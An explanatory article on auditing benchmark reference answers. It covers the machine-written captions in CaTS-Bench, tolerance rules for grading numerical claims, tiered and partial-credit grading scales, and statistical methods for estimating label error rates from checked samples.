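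The researchers also checked whether Gemini had filled in a template. They turned each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compared all 8 million or so pairs, and counted a pair as near-identical if its similarity was above 0.95. On average, 2.3% of pairs qualified, which they describe as rare. But each caption belongs to 4,004 pairs, so the average caption is near-identical to about 92 others. The rate depends heavily on the model that produces the numbers, ranging from 0.04% to 8.29% across nine models, so it is hard to say how repetitive the captions are. Any mistake in a stock phrase would recur wherever the phrase did, though repetition alone would not make a caption false.

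In the last of these tests, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the benchmark rewards models for sounding like Gemini. They took the reference captions from four of the 11 domains and had three other models, GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama, reword them without changing any facts. They then scored six tested models against each set of references and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it to 0.94. The correlation averaged 0.927 across five measures of textual similarity, so the order hardly changed.

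This is reassuring about style, with some reservations. The lowest correlation, 0.814, was for BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences a caption shares with the reference. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the original reference captions and was also tested on them, scored 0.132 on BLEU, compared with 0.105 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was slightly ahead when GPT-4o or Llama had reworded the references, and Gemini was slightly ahead when Gemma had reworded them. Most of Gemini's lead on this measure therefore came from its wording. The six models also differ a great deal in quality, which makes their order easy to preserve. None of them had been fine-tuned on Gemini's captions, and fine-tuned models are the most likely to have picked up its style.

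The rewording does not seem to have kept every number intact either. The numeric score depends only on which numbers the reference contains, so a faithful paraphrase should leave it unchanged. But the score for Idefics 2, a small open model, fell from 0.458 to between 0.389 and 0.420. The paraphrasing models may have dropped some figures or written them out as words.

The test could not have revealed false references in any case, because the instruction to preserve every fact also covered any false claims. If Gemini gave the wrong month for a peak, all the reworded captions should repeat it. The rankings would then agree perfectly, even though every model that gave the right month disagreed with all four references.

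### From 579 edited captions to 1,746

Work on the benchmark was under way by July 2025, when the paper's first author completed a master's thesis based on it. Zhou and colleagues posted the first public version of the paper on 25 September 2025 and a fourth on 12 January 2026, and by then they had dropped the word "Numeric" from the title. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

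In the first version, the main references were Gemini's unedited captions. People had revised a further 579 test captions from four domains: agriculture, crime, demography and Walmart sales. (The counts for these domains add up to only 549, which includes all their test windows.) The later version has 1,746 human-rewritten captions, about three times as many. Zhou and colleagues report that four models wrote the drafts and two of the authors edited them. For the original set, the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and Llama 90B, so the drafts don't all share one model's tendencies.

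The editors followed a list of rules. They removed speculation and causal claims that the series and metadata could not support, named clear patterns such as a V shape, included maxima, averages and percentage changes where relevant, and varied the phrasing to make the captions read more naturally. The oracle's instructions already ruled out added information, so the need for a rule against speculation suggests that the drafts did not reliably follow them. Gemini's unedited captions presumably still contain such speculation, as the one about Luxembourg does, and the manual check had no category for it.

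Editing improves a caption only where the editor notices a problem. The two authors who edited the captions could see the series, the chart and the metadata, so a wrong trend should have been fairly easy to spot, but finding a wrong percentage takes a calculation. If the Walmart dates were out of order, the charts the editors saw were scrambled too.

Other researchers have since revised the references again. *LineupRL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write captions that let a reader pick out the right series. Its charts carry no dates, places or long-term statistics, so the researchers found none of the CaTS-Bench references usable as written. They had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, rewrite 2,969 of them. The model replaced calendar dates with relative positions, removed comparisons with statistics from outside the series, and kept the other observations in order with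 their numbers unchanged.

The rewriting removed the historical means that no tested model could have known. But Claude saw only the text of each caption, not the series or the chart, so it could not have corrected a false number. If a caption reported a 35% increase that should have been 31%, the rewriting would have removed the dates but left the error.

### Scores against the two sets of references

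Models score lower against the human-edited captions than against Gemini's, and the difference is largest for fine-tuned models. In the later version, Idefics 2, fine-tuned on the benchmark's training captions, has a BLEU score of 0.278 against Gemini's captions and 0.131 against the human-edited ones. In the first version, the scores were 0.290 and 0.132.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in wording, which BLEU measures, rather than from people finding a great deal to correct. The paraphrase test offers a way to check this because it used the same four domains as the first set of human-revised captions. The averages below are for the six models in that test, none of them fine-tuned.

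| Reference captions | Average BLEU of six models |
|---|---|
| Gemini's, all 11 domains | 0.100 |
| Gemini's, four domains | 0.094 |
| Gemini's reworded by other models, same four domains | 0.056 |
| Revised by people, same four domains | 0.060 |

The change of domains accounts for very little of the drop. Rewording Gemini's captions, with instructions to keep every fact, lowered the scores slightly more than human revision did. We can therefore tell almost nothing from a BLEU drop of this size about whether the original captions were true, since the score would have fallen whether the editors corrected many errors or few.

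Fine-tuned models lose more than the others when human-revised references replace Gemini's, because they trained on some 16,000 captions that Gemini had written and learned its phrases and its way of choosing facts. The fine-tuned Idefics 2 led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.153 when scored against Gemini's references in the first version. Its lead fell by about two-thirds, to 0.053, against the human-revised references.

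One fine-tuned model, QwenVL, seems to show the opposite, with 0.082 against the synthetic references and 0.126 against the revised ones, but this is probably due to a copying mistake in the table. Its synthetic scores are almost identical to those of the untuned QwenVL.

The numeric score depends less on wording than BLEU does, and its gap is much smaller. Against the revised captions, Idefics 2 fell from 0.733 to 0.691 and GPT-4o from 0.644 to 0.627. The drops would probably have been bigger if the editors had replaced a large share of the figures. The small drops fit a low error rate for the statistics, but they are weak evidence because the two sets of scores cover different domains and the 5% tolerance would hide small corrections.

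The choice of references affects the ranking less than the scores. The best fine-tuned models beat the large commercial ones on BLEU with either set, so both sets suggest that fine-tuning helps, but it is less clear what it helps with. The fine-tuned models may describe time series better, or they may have learned which facts a CaTS-Bench caption usually contains and in what order. Testing against the human-edited captions can't settle this, because those captions began as drafts from the same pipeline and still follow much the same plan. Captions that people wrote from scratch would be a better test, and Zhou and colleagues had 22 of those for their comparison of human and machine style.

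## Sorting answers into exact, near and incorrect

Grading captions only as right or wrong can hide a real difference in quality. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) describe a very large collection of web videos for training models, in which one model captioned the pictures and another the sound. They audited 134 captions of each kind and judged 106 of each accurate (79.1%), so the video and audio captions look equally good on a two-grade scale.

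The auditors separated minor errors from major ones. They found major errors in 3 of the 28 faulty video captions and 8 of the 28 faulty audio captions; the rest had minor errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that audio captions are more prone to substantial errors. They may be right, but with only 11 major errors in all, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about one time in five.

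Each extra grade adds a boundary that someone has to define. For a number, the boundary is a *tolerance*, which is how far an answer can be from the true value and still get the grade. For other claims, the boundary has to be described in words. Someone also has to decide whether a middle grade counts as right, wrong or something in between.

### How far off a number can be

The CaTS-Bench audit counts an answer as exact within ±0.05 and near within ±0.1, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether these limits are *absolute* (in the units of the data) or *relative* (a percentage of the true value). Absolute is the plainer reading. Rounding a number correctly to one decimal place changes it by at most 0.05, which may explain the limit for exact answers. But 0.05 can also mean 5%, and the paper uses a 5% relative tolerance elsewhere.

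The two readings often give different results. In the table below, 17 and 18 are the true and stated averages in the bicycle caption, and 31.1% and 35% are the true and stated increases in the caption about Indian farm productivity. The other values are invented.

| True value | Stated value | Absolute reading (±0.05, ±0.1) | Relative reading (±5%, ±10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,480 | 12,500 | incorrect | exact (0.16% off) |
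| 12.48 thousand | 12.50 thousand | exact | exact (0.16% off) |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | exact | incorrect (40% off) |
| 17 | 18 | incorrect | near (5.9% off) |
| 31.1% | 35% | incorrect | incorrect (12.5% off) |
| 0.311 | 0.35 | exact | incorrect (12.5% off) |
| 0 | 0.04 | exact | undefined |

With an absolute tolerance, an answer of 12,500 counts as incorrect when the true value is 12,480, although most readers would call it sensible rounding. Weekly sales at a Walmart store run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so almost any rounded sales figure would fail. But a standard deviation of 0.14 counts as exact when the true value is 0.10, although it is 40% too large.

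The absolute grade also depends on the units. The sales figure would be graded exact if the caption gave it in thousands, and the farm increase would be graded exact if the caption and the checking sheet both gave it as a fraction. Changing the units doesn't change the size of the mistake, so a sound rule would give it the same grade.

A relative tolerance avoids this problem but has others. It is undefined when the true value is zero and very strict when the value is close to zero. It also depends on where the scale puts zero. Reporting 1°C instead of 2°C is an error of 50%, but in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the same error is about 0.4%.

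A more serious problem is that a relative tolerance can be very lax when a series varies little compared with its level. If life expectancy in a country is 75 years, 5% is almost four years, which is more than many countries gain in a decade. A caption could report a peak the country has never reached and still count as exact. The rule is useless for calendar years, because 5% of 2012 is about a century. Dates need a tolerance measured in the steps of the series, such as the right month or one month either side.

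Auditors can fix some of these faults by combining rules. They could accept a number within either a small percentage or a small absolute distance chosen for that dataset. For peaks and averages, they could measure the error against the range of the series, so a flat series gets a tighter tolerance than a volatile one.

They could also ask whether the stated number is a correct rounding of the true one. The answer 12,500 passes this test because it is 12,480 rounded to the nearest hundred, while 0.14 fails because no rounding turns 0.10 into 0.14. This test comes closest to how people judge numbers in prose, but it needs a minimum precision, because 10,000 is also a correct rounding of 12,480, to the nearest ten thousand.

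### A reference needs a tighter tolerance than an answer

A tolerance that suits grading a tested model's answer may not suit grading a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues used their 5% relative tolerance to grade the tested models' answers. They argue that this threshold is widely accepted and catches meaningful errors while allowing for rounding.

Two measures use this sorting. One compares the statistics that a model states with the true values. The other, the numeric score, compares them with the numbers in the reference caption, so mistakes in the caption affect only this score.

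For example, the bicycle caption's average of 18 counts as "near" on the relative reading, but a tested model that correctly answers 17 is 5.6% away from 18 and gets no credit.

Suppose the scorer accepts anything within 5% of the reference. It will then reject the true value whenever the reference is more than 5.3% too high or 4.8% too low. The near tier covers references that are off by 5% to 10%, so nearly all of them make the scorer reject a perfect answer, just as a wildly wrong reference would.

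Smaller errors in the reference also shift the range of answers the scorer accepts. If the true value is 100 and the reference is 104, the scorer accepts answers from 98.8 to 109.2, so an answer that is 2% too low fails while one that is 9% too high passes.

If the audit's error limits are absolute, the audit is mostly too strict. An error of 0.05 exceeds 5% only when the value is below about 1, and an error of 0.1 only when it is below about 2. For larger values, a near reference leaves the true answer within the scorer's tolerance, and so do many references that would count as incorrect in the audit. For example, a model that correctly answers 12,480 is still marked correct when the reference is 12,500.

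It therefore makes sense to base the audit's tolerance on the scorer's. If the scorer allows a 5% error, the audit might require references to be within 1%, which leaves most of the allowance for the tested models' own errors.

Zhou and colleagues also treat omissions differently when scoring models and when auditing reference captions. Their numeric score for models weights coverage of the reference's numbers at 0.7 and accuracy at 0.3, because they consider omitting a critical figure often worse than a small rounding difference. Their audit had no penalty for omissions, so a reference caption could leave out an important figure without losing credit.

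### Grades in words

Many claims contain no number, and Zhou and colleagues don't define a near match for a trend. If a caption says that bicycle sales "rose steadily" when they dipped in 2017, one checker might pass the claim because the direction is right, and another might fail it because of the word "steadily". An auditor could prevent this by deciding in advance that a claim is near if the direction is right but the qualifier is wrong, and incorrect if the direction is wrong.

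For video captions, Hochlehnert and colleagues defined a minor error as a localised mistake in a broadly correct caption, such as a wrong action, object or colour. A major error substantially misrepresents the video. The faults were 17 wrong actions, 7 wrong objects and 4 wrong scene descriptions. Only three captions had major errors, so the auditors must have graded at least 14 of the wrong actions as minor.

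That seems lenient for captions of at most 20 words, where the action may be most of the content. It may suit training data, since a model can still learn from a caption that gets the people and setting right but the action wrong. In a benchmark that asks what someone is doing, the same caption would make the answer key wrong.

The middle grade in LAION-BVD also differs from the one in CaTS-Bench. A near claim in CaTS-Bench is a number that is slightly off, while a LAION-BVD caption with a minor error may contain a false claim among true ones. For example, a caption that calls a red car blue would count as a minor error in an audit of captions, but as one incorrect claim and several correct ones in an audit of claims. The shares of middle grades in the two audits would therefore not be comparable even if both were known.

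#### Four options and a reason

*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used a four-point scale to correct a test based on MSCOCO, the image collection behind POPE. In the test, a model must find the image that matches a caption, or the reverse. Only the caption's original image counts as correct, but a caption about a man with a tennis racket, for example, fits many of the images.

Five models proposed further matches, and crowd workers judged about 43,000 pairs. Workers could answer "100% YES", "Partially YES, but", "Mostly NO, because" or "100% NO". The researchers left out "Not Sure" because they feared that workers would choose it every time. Each batch of 20 pairs also contained one known match and one known mismatch to check the workers. The researchers rejected 807 of the 2,969 completed batches.

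In the first of two rounds, workers who chose a middle option had to give reasons. In the researchers' example, the caption describes a gray horse grazing in a field, but the photograph shows two horses, one gray and one white. The right choice is "Partially YES", and the reasons are quantity and colour.

On average, 46.7% of the reasons were that the caption described the main things wrongly, most often their number or colour. Another 30.4% were that it mentioned something not in the image, 18.2% that it left out the main things, and 4.7% that it was ungrammatical or confusing. The four options alone would not have shown that more than a fifth of the reasons concerned omissions or language, which don't make a caption false.

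Chun and colleagues found the reasons less useful than expected and dropped them in the second round, which let them cut the payment per batch from $1.40 to $0.65. This was reasonable because they only needed to know whether a caption and an image matched. The reasons are more useful in an audit of reference captions, because a false detail and a missing one need different corrections.

About 96% to 97% of the original matches that the workers checked were right. But the original answers included only 21% of the captions that workers accepted for an image, and 14% of the images that they accepted for a caption. A check of the original answers alone would not have found these missing matches. For the captions and images studied, the extended test has 3.6 times as many matching captions and 8.5 times as many matching images as the original.

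The order of 25 tested models changed too. Chun and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When both versions of the test were scored only on whether a model's first choice was a match, the correlation between the original and extended rankings was 0.72. It fell to 0.47 when the extended version was scored with a new measure that also counts good choices further down the list. Some of the reordering therefore comes from the new measure rather than from better labels.

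#### When the checker cannot tell

Leaving out "Not Sure" gives every pair a verdict, but some verdicts will be guesses. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes an "uncertain" label instead. The paper's system rewards a model for each good claim in its video captions, and a second model labels every claim as supported by the video, in conflict with it, or uncertain. The second model is told to choose "uncertain" when in doubt, for example because something blocks the view.

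"Uncertain" should be a separate grade from "near", with its own count. The checker knows that a near claim is slightly off, while an uncertain claim may be entirely right or entirely wrong. In the reward that Gao and colleagues use, uncertain claims earn nothing, just like false ones, which is a sensible way to discourage guessing in a model under training. In an audit, counting uncertain claims as false would inflate the error rate, and counting them as correct would lower it.

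#### Eight kinds of answer

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses eight ranked classes to describe how a model's answer to an open question compares with the reference answer.

| Class | What the answer contains | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | the same content as the reference | 6 |
| Equivalent | the same meaning in other words | 6 |
| Alternative-correct | a different answer that is also right | 6 |
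| Overinclusive-valid | the right answer and true extra information | 5 |
| Partial | only part of the required information | 4 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | the right answer and false extra information | 2 |
| Invalid | a wrong answer | 1 |
| Contradictory | a contradiction of the reference or the question's premise | 0 |

A three-grade scale might group answers ranked 5, 4 and 2 together as "near", although one includes too much, one includes too little and one contains a falsehood. Yotkova and colleagues accept that some uses may call for ranking partial answers above overinclusive-valid ones. Their own automatic measure usually does this, scoring the overinclusive-valid answer higher in only 16% of comparisons.

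These classes suit the answers of tested models, but some would need a different value in an audit of references. Suppose the question is "Name three cities in Europe" and the reference lists Paris, Madrid and Berlin. A model that answers Oslo, Vienna and Rome deserves full marks. If the scorer accepts only the three cities in the reference, the reference is faulty, even though all three are in Europe. Similarly, true extra information does little harm in a model's answer, but in a reference it can make the scorer expect facts that nobody asked for, such as the long-term means in CaTS-Bench.

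More classes give checkers more chances to disagree. To build their dataset, Yotkova and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write answers to fit each class, and people then labelled 1,638 of them. Cohen's kappa between the human labels and the intended classes was 0.779. Ordinary kappa weights all disagreements equally, so confusing "exact" with "equivalent" counts as much as confusing it with "contradictory".

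Weighted kappa gives more weight to disagreements between classes that are further apart. With eight classes, a disagreement of one step counts one-seventh as much as the largest possible one under the usual linear weights, and one forty-ninth as much under quadratic weights. Here kappa was 0.825 with linear weights and 0.879 with quadratic weights, so most disagreements were probably between neighbouring classes.

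This is encouraging, but only one person labelled each answer, so the figures don't measure how often two people would agree. In addition, Claude wrote each answer to fit a requested class, which probably made the answers clearer examples of their classes than ordinary answers would be.

#### Bands of confidence

Gao and colleagues assign a range of scores to each verbal grade. A model compares each claim in a new caption with the claims in a reference caption written by another model, and gives the best match a confidence score. The score is 0.9 to 1.0 for the same fact in different words, 0.7 to 0.8 if the details differ harmlessly ("a large brown dog" and "a brown Labrador"), 0.5 to 0.6 if important attributes are missing ("a cat" and "a black cat with white paws"), and 0.4 or less for different facts. Another rule caps the score at 0.5 if the new claim omits a key attribute such as colour,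 quantity or size.

The examples make the bands easier to apply, but the rules conflict. If the reference mentions a large brown dog and the new caption mentions a brown Labrador, the example suggests a score of at least 0.7. But the new caption omits the dog's size, so another rule limits the score to 0.5. The reward depends only on whether two claims match, and that can change with the rule applied. A finer scale still leaves the problem of where to put the boundary.

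### What a near answer earns

The headline figure depends on how much credit the auditors give to answers graded "near". The possible figures for the LAION-BVD captions are as follows.

| Credit for a minor error | Audio captions | Video captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 97.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| 0 | 79.1% | 79.1% |

With the same captions and the same judgments, changing the credit rule can move the audio figure by 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the strictest figure is about 13.6 points wide, so the choice of rule can matter as much as sampling error. The rule also determines whether the video captions look better than the audio captions or just as good.

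With full credit for minor errors, the score is 94.0%, which is the share of audio captions without a major error and a reasonable standard for training data. With no credit, it is 79.1%, the share in which the auditors noticed no error, which is closer to what an answer key needs. The half-credit score of 86.6% is harder to interpret because it is an average, not a share of captions. Half credit would make sense if a minor error did about half as much harm as a major one, but that would need evidence.

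The choice matters even more in *ECCV Caption*. Workers answered "100% YES" for 36% of pairs and "Partially YES" for another 37%, averaged over the five models that proposed the pairs. Counting both answers as matches, as Chun and colleagues did, raises the share from 36% to 73%. They acknowledge that this lets in some doubtful pairs, which they describe as plausible rather than wrong.

Partial credit can also change which model looks best. Yotkova and colleagues had people sort 999 answers from each of three older models into the eight classes. In the table below, the top four classes get full credit, the bottom three get none, and only the credit for partial answers varies.

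| Credit for a partial answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 88.5% | 78.4% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 84.8% | 65.8% |
| 0 | 82.8% | 81.2% | 53.3% |

Qwen leads when partial answers get full credit and GPT-4o leads when they get none, although the gaps are small enough that chance may explain them. The choice of rule affects Gemini much more, because a quarter of its answers were partial. It trails GPT-4o by 8 points with full credit and by almost 30 with no credit.

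Partial credit also affects what a model learns to write when it trains on the score. Gao and colleagues give half credit to claims that the video supports but the reference caption does not mention. Suppose a caption makes ten claims of one type, such as actions. The video supports eight of them, and five of those eight match the reference. The caption earns 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 points out of 10 for precision. It would earn 8 if the other three supported claims got full credit, and 5 if they got none.

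The researchers had to limit this extra credit in the coverage part of the reward, because otherwise the captioner could raise its score by adding true but redundant details. They chose the value of one half after preliminary experiments, without a systematic search, so it is a practical setting for training, not a general estimate of what a near answer is worth.

### What a tiered audit has to report

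If auditors publish enough detail for readers to apply their own tolerance or credit rule, they don't have to find the one correct rule. For numerical claims, it is best to publish each stated value beside the true value, with its units. Readers can then count how many claims are within 0.1, 1% or 5% of the true value. For CaTS-Bench, this would have required little more than publishing the verification sheets.

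An audit that reports its results only as grades needs to define the boundaries between them in full, including whether each tolerance is absolute or relative and how the auditors treated rounding, zeros and dates. For verbal grades, readers need the definitions and a few examples close to each boundary, where graders are most likely to disagree. Readers also need to know whether the auditors graded individual claims or whole captions, and how accurate a reference answer has to be for the benchmark's scorer to accept a correct answer.

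The most useful figures are the counts of exact, near and incorrect answers, with uncertain cases counted separately and near answers divided by type of error. Researchers can then give a headline percentage with a short note on how it was calculated, such as "79.1% accurate, with minor errors counted as wrong".

Hochlehnert and colleagues published all three counts for both of their audits, so readers can calculate the headline figure under any credit rule. For CaTS-Bench, the same calculation gives only a range. If the 98.6% includes near claims, giving them half credit would put the result between 49.3%, if every accepted claim was near, and 98.6%, if every one was exact. The true figure is probably close to the top of that range, because the oracle could simply copy most of the statistics.

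## From checked claims to an error rate

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number checked. The result depends on what counts as one answer, what nobody checked, and how the auditors chose the answers they checked.

### Claims, captions and items

The more claims a caption makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If it makes *k* claims, each right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the caption contains at least one error with probability 1 − *p*ᵏ. At the 98.6% accuracy reported for claims in CaTS-Bench, the label error rate would be 1.4% per claim, but 6.8% for captions with five claims and 13.2% for captions with ten.

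The formula overestimates the share of faulty captions when errors cluster in the same captions. With 1.4% of claims wrong and five claims per caption, that share could range from 1.4%, if every faulty caption is wrong in all five claims, to 7.0%, if no caption has more than one error. The formula gives 6.8%, close to the maximum, because independent errors rarely fall in the same caption when errors are rare. Its estimate is therefore close to the worst case for an accurate oracle.

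In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) measured both rates. They showed 500 traffic photographs to three models, three times each, and asked for short sentences such as "There are cars." People then marked each sentence as correct or incorrect, ignoring those longer than 50 characters. A caption with any incorrect sentence counted as incorrect.

The paper prints one sample caption per model. The last two columns below use the number of sentences in that caption that were short enough to count.

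| Model | Correct sentences | Correct captions | Sentences in sample caption | Correct captions by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.1% | 8 | 96.8% |
| MiniCPM-V | 94.8% | 88% | 2 | 89.9% |
| LLaVA | 85.6% | 71.9% | 4 | 53.7% |

The formula works well for GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V but badly for LLaVA. It would fit LLaVA too if LLaVA's captions averaged about two short sentences, which is possible because one caption is a poor guide to a model's usual length. If four sentences is typical, the errors must cluster, with about two wrong sentences in each faulty caption. That would be unsurprising, since a model has more to get wrong when describing a dark or crowded street than an empty road.

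The choice between an error rate per claim and one per caption depends on how the benchmark uses the caption. CaTS-Bench's numeric score deducts part of a mark for each number that doesn't match, so the rate per claim is more relevant. The rate per caption would matter more if a scorer accepted or rejected answers based on the whole caption.

The rate per benchmark item can differ from both. CaTS-Bench also has 910 multiple-choice questions, some of which ask for the caption that fits a given series. If the correct caption has one wrong date, it may still clearly be the best option, so the question remains valid. But if several questions come from one caption, a single false claim can invalidate them all.

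### What nobody checked

The error rate from a keyword search applies only to the kinds of claim the search looks for. Suppose a search covers 70% of all claims and 1.4% of those are wrong, while 10% of the remaining claims are wrong. The overall error rate is then 0.7 × 1.4% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 4.0%, nearly three times the rate among the checked claims. The 70% and 10% are invented. The CaTS-Bench check had no category for dates or percentages, so the real values can't be estimated from it.

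Checks can also cover some kinds of listed claim more thoroughly than others. Zhou and colleagues report the lowest accuracies for claims of stability and fluctuation. They checked only 132 of these claims, although 2,276 of the 4,005 test captions contain words for stability or fluctuation. They checked 467 claims of upward trends, although fewer captions (1,987) contain words for those. Weighting the stability and fluctuation claims by how often they appear in the captions would probably lower the 98.6% by a few tenths of a point.

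The traffic captions show how much a check can miss when it covers only some kinds of object. The photographs came from Waymo, a maker of self-driving cars, with human labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. When Mahawatta Dona and colleagues compared the captions with these labels, all three models had a precision of 100%, meaning that they never reported one of these objects when it was absent. Yet 14.4% of LLaVA's sentences were wrong. The model often invented fire hydrants and parking meters, which the labels did not cover.

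Checking a caption's claims cannot reveal what it leaves out, so an auditor also needs a list of what the caption should mention. Waymo's labels can serve as that list. Almost all of GPT-4o's captions were free of false sentences, but together they mentioned 78% of what the labels recorded (their recall). LLaVA's recall was 56%.

MiniCPM-V's recall was only 26%, but this figure is doubtful. The model often wrote sentences that were too long to count, and Mahawatta Dona and colleagues say that it did not seem to miss anything. They also give the same figures for this model in another test, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

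Auditors would have to write their own list of what a caption should mention, because a time series doesn't come with one. For example, they could require the overall direction, the highest and lowest points and any large reversal. They could then report omissions as a separate rate.

### How far chance could move the figure

Zhou and colleagues found 49 of 50 captions correct when the oracle had the metadata. The Wald interval, the simplest formula for a 95% interval, puts the true share between 94.1% and an impossible 101.9%, and its lower end is too optimistic. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn against using this formula for shares close to 0 or 1, which is where the error rates of good datasets lie. Wilson's method gives 89.5% to 99.6%, and the exact method they recommend gives 89.4% to 99.9%. The result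 is therefore compatible with one caption in ten being wrong.

This result counts whole captions, so we can compare it with the claim rate. The 93.2% expected for captions with five claims is inside the interval, and the 86.8% expected for captions with ten is just outside it. The two checks are consistent if a typical caption has about five claims.

The larger check found about 41 errors in 2,879 claims, or 1.4%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 1.9%. This treats every claim as a separate random draw, although many of the claims share a caption. If the errors within a caption are correlated, a second claim from the same caption adds less information than one from a new caption. With *k* claims per caption and a correlation of *r* between their errors, *n* claims are worth only

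*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With five claims per caption and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,879 claims are worth about 1,600, and the interval widens to 0.9% to 2.1%. If the claims in a caption were always all right or all wrong, they would be worth 576, and the interval would be 0.7% to 2.8%.

For this reason, Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole units, such as an image rather than one labelled object in it. For captions, that means drawing captions at random and checking every claim in each. This also gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of captions that contain an error, without assuming that errors are independent.

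#### How many to check

For a dataset of 1,000 labels with a 5% error rate, Klie and colleagues calculate that checking 100 labels gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and checking 200 gives 2.75. Samples of this size are common. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveys papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 298 that used human annotators, only 18% reported an error rate. The median sample behind the reported rates was 200, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

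The survey recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. That gives a margin of about 2 points when 5% of labels are wrong. This margin is enough to tell a good dataset from a poor one, but it is less useful for an oracle that is wrong 1% or 2% of the time. Estimating an error rate of 1.4% to within half a point takes about 2,100 independent checks. Zhou and colleagues checked more than enough claims by this standard.

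Deciding whether an answer key is good enough often takes fewer checks than estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues borrow *acceptance sampling* from manufacturing, where inspectors accept or reject a batch without estimating its exact error rate. In one version, inspectors check items one at a time and stop once they have seen enough to decide, based on the number of errors so far.

They tried this on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, aiming to accept error rates of 1% or less and reject rates of 3% or more. The method took 462 checks on average, while a sufficiently narrow interval would have taken at least 992. But the known error rate was 2.0%, midway between the two limits, and the verdicts were inconclusive.

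If auditors keep recalculating an ordinary 95% interval and stop checking as soon as they like the result, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this problem by using a *confidence sequence*, a kind of interval that remains valid whenever the checking stops. The method starts with every possible value of the error rate and rules out values as evidence against them builds up. Checking ends when the remaining range is narrow enough.

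### Suspicious items and random ones

The error rate in a targeted sample can be far from the rate in the whole dataset, as it was for TACRED. TACRED is a collection of sentences, each labelled with the relation between two things it mentions, such as a person and an employer.

| Items checked | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|
| 300 chosen at random by the dataset's makers | about 6.7% |
| About 5,000 that models most often got wrong | about 50% |
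| All | 23.9% |

The middle figure comes from *TACRED Revisited* (2020), which also included an easier control group. *Re-TACRED* (2021), which covered the full dataset, notes that the results for the hardest sentences are difficult to generalise. Those results overstated the overall error rate by a factor of two.

The random sample was off by an even larger ratio, and chance can't explain the gap. If 20 of 300 labels are wrong, the 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 10.1%, far below 23.9%. The first checkers must have missed many errors or applied a looser standard.

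#### Combining the two

A targeted sample can contribute to an overall rate if auditors also draw a random sample from the items they did not target. They multiply each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset, then add the results. If the targeted items make up a share *w* of the dataset, the overall rate is

*w* × (rate among targeted items) + (1 − *w*) × (rate among the rest).

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, checked the answers in a benchmark of 12,726 synthetic product descriptions from Amazon. Each item asks whether a description supports a stated fact, such as that a laptop stand is silver, and the program that generated the item also supplied the answer. Seven models, each with three prompts, then voted on every answer. The vote contradicted 1,416 answers, and experts found that 946 of these (66.8%) were wrong.

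If all the undisputed answers were right, 92.6% of the original answers would be correct. To test that assumption, an expert checked 400 undisputed answers and found 12 wrong, or 3.0%. But the models had been split on 300 of the 400, a larger share than in the dataset, and all 12 errors were among those 300. The calculation therefore needs to treat disputed answers, undisputed answers on which the models were split, and other undisputed answers as three separate groups.

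| Group | Share of dataset | Wrong answers | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the vote | 11.1% | 66.8% | 7.4 points |
| Undisputed, models split | 52.6% | 4.0% | 2.1 points |
| Undisputed, models unanimous | 36.3% | 0% | 0 points |
| All | 100% | | 9.5% |

The original answers were thus about 90.5% correct, two points below the first estimate. Correcting the disputed answers raises that by 7.4 points to 97.9%, with a 95% interval of 96.7% to 99.0%.

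That interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the error rate in unanimous cases as exactly zero. If 3% of those answers were wrong, the overall error rate would be 1.1 points higher, but a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. The expert was also unsure about six answers, which Scarinci and colleagues counted as correct. They also report that counting these as wrong raises the remaining error rate from 2.1% to 3.0%.

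The untargeted items need their own representative sample. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 508 questions in which a model must write a database query. An AI review flagged 73 questions whose reference query looked faulty, and two experts judged 54.8% of these defective, compared with 20.0% of a control group of examined questions.

After weighting, the estimate for all 508 questions was 17.5%, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. This is lower than the rate in either group, so the remaining questions must have had fewer defects. Applying the control group's 20.0% to every unflagged question would have given about 25%.

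#### Allowing for mistakes by the checkers

The same weighting can include a correction for checkers who make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If checkers approve a share *s* of right answers and a share *a* of wrong ones, and they approve a share *q* overall, then

true accuracy = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

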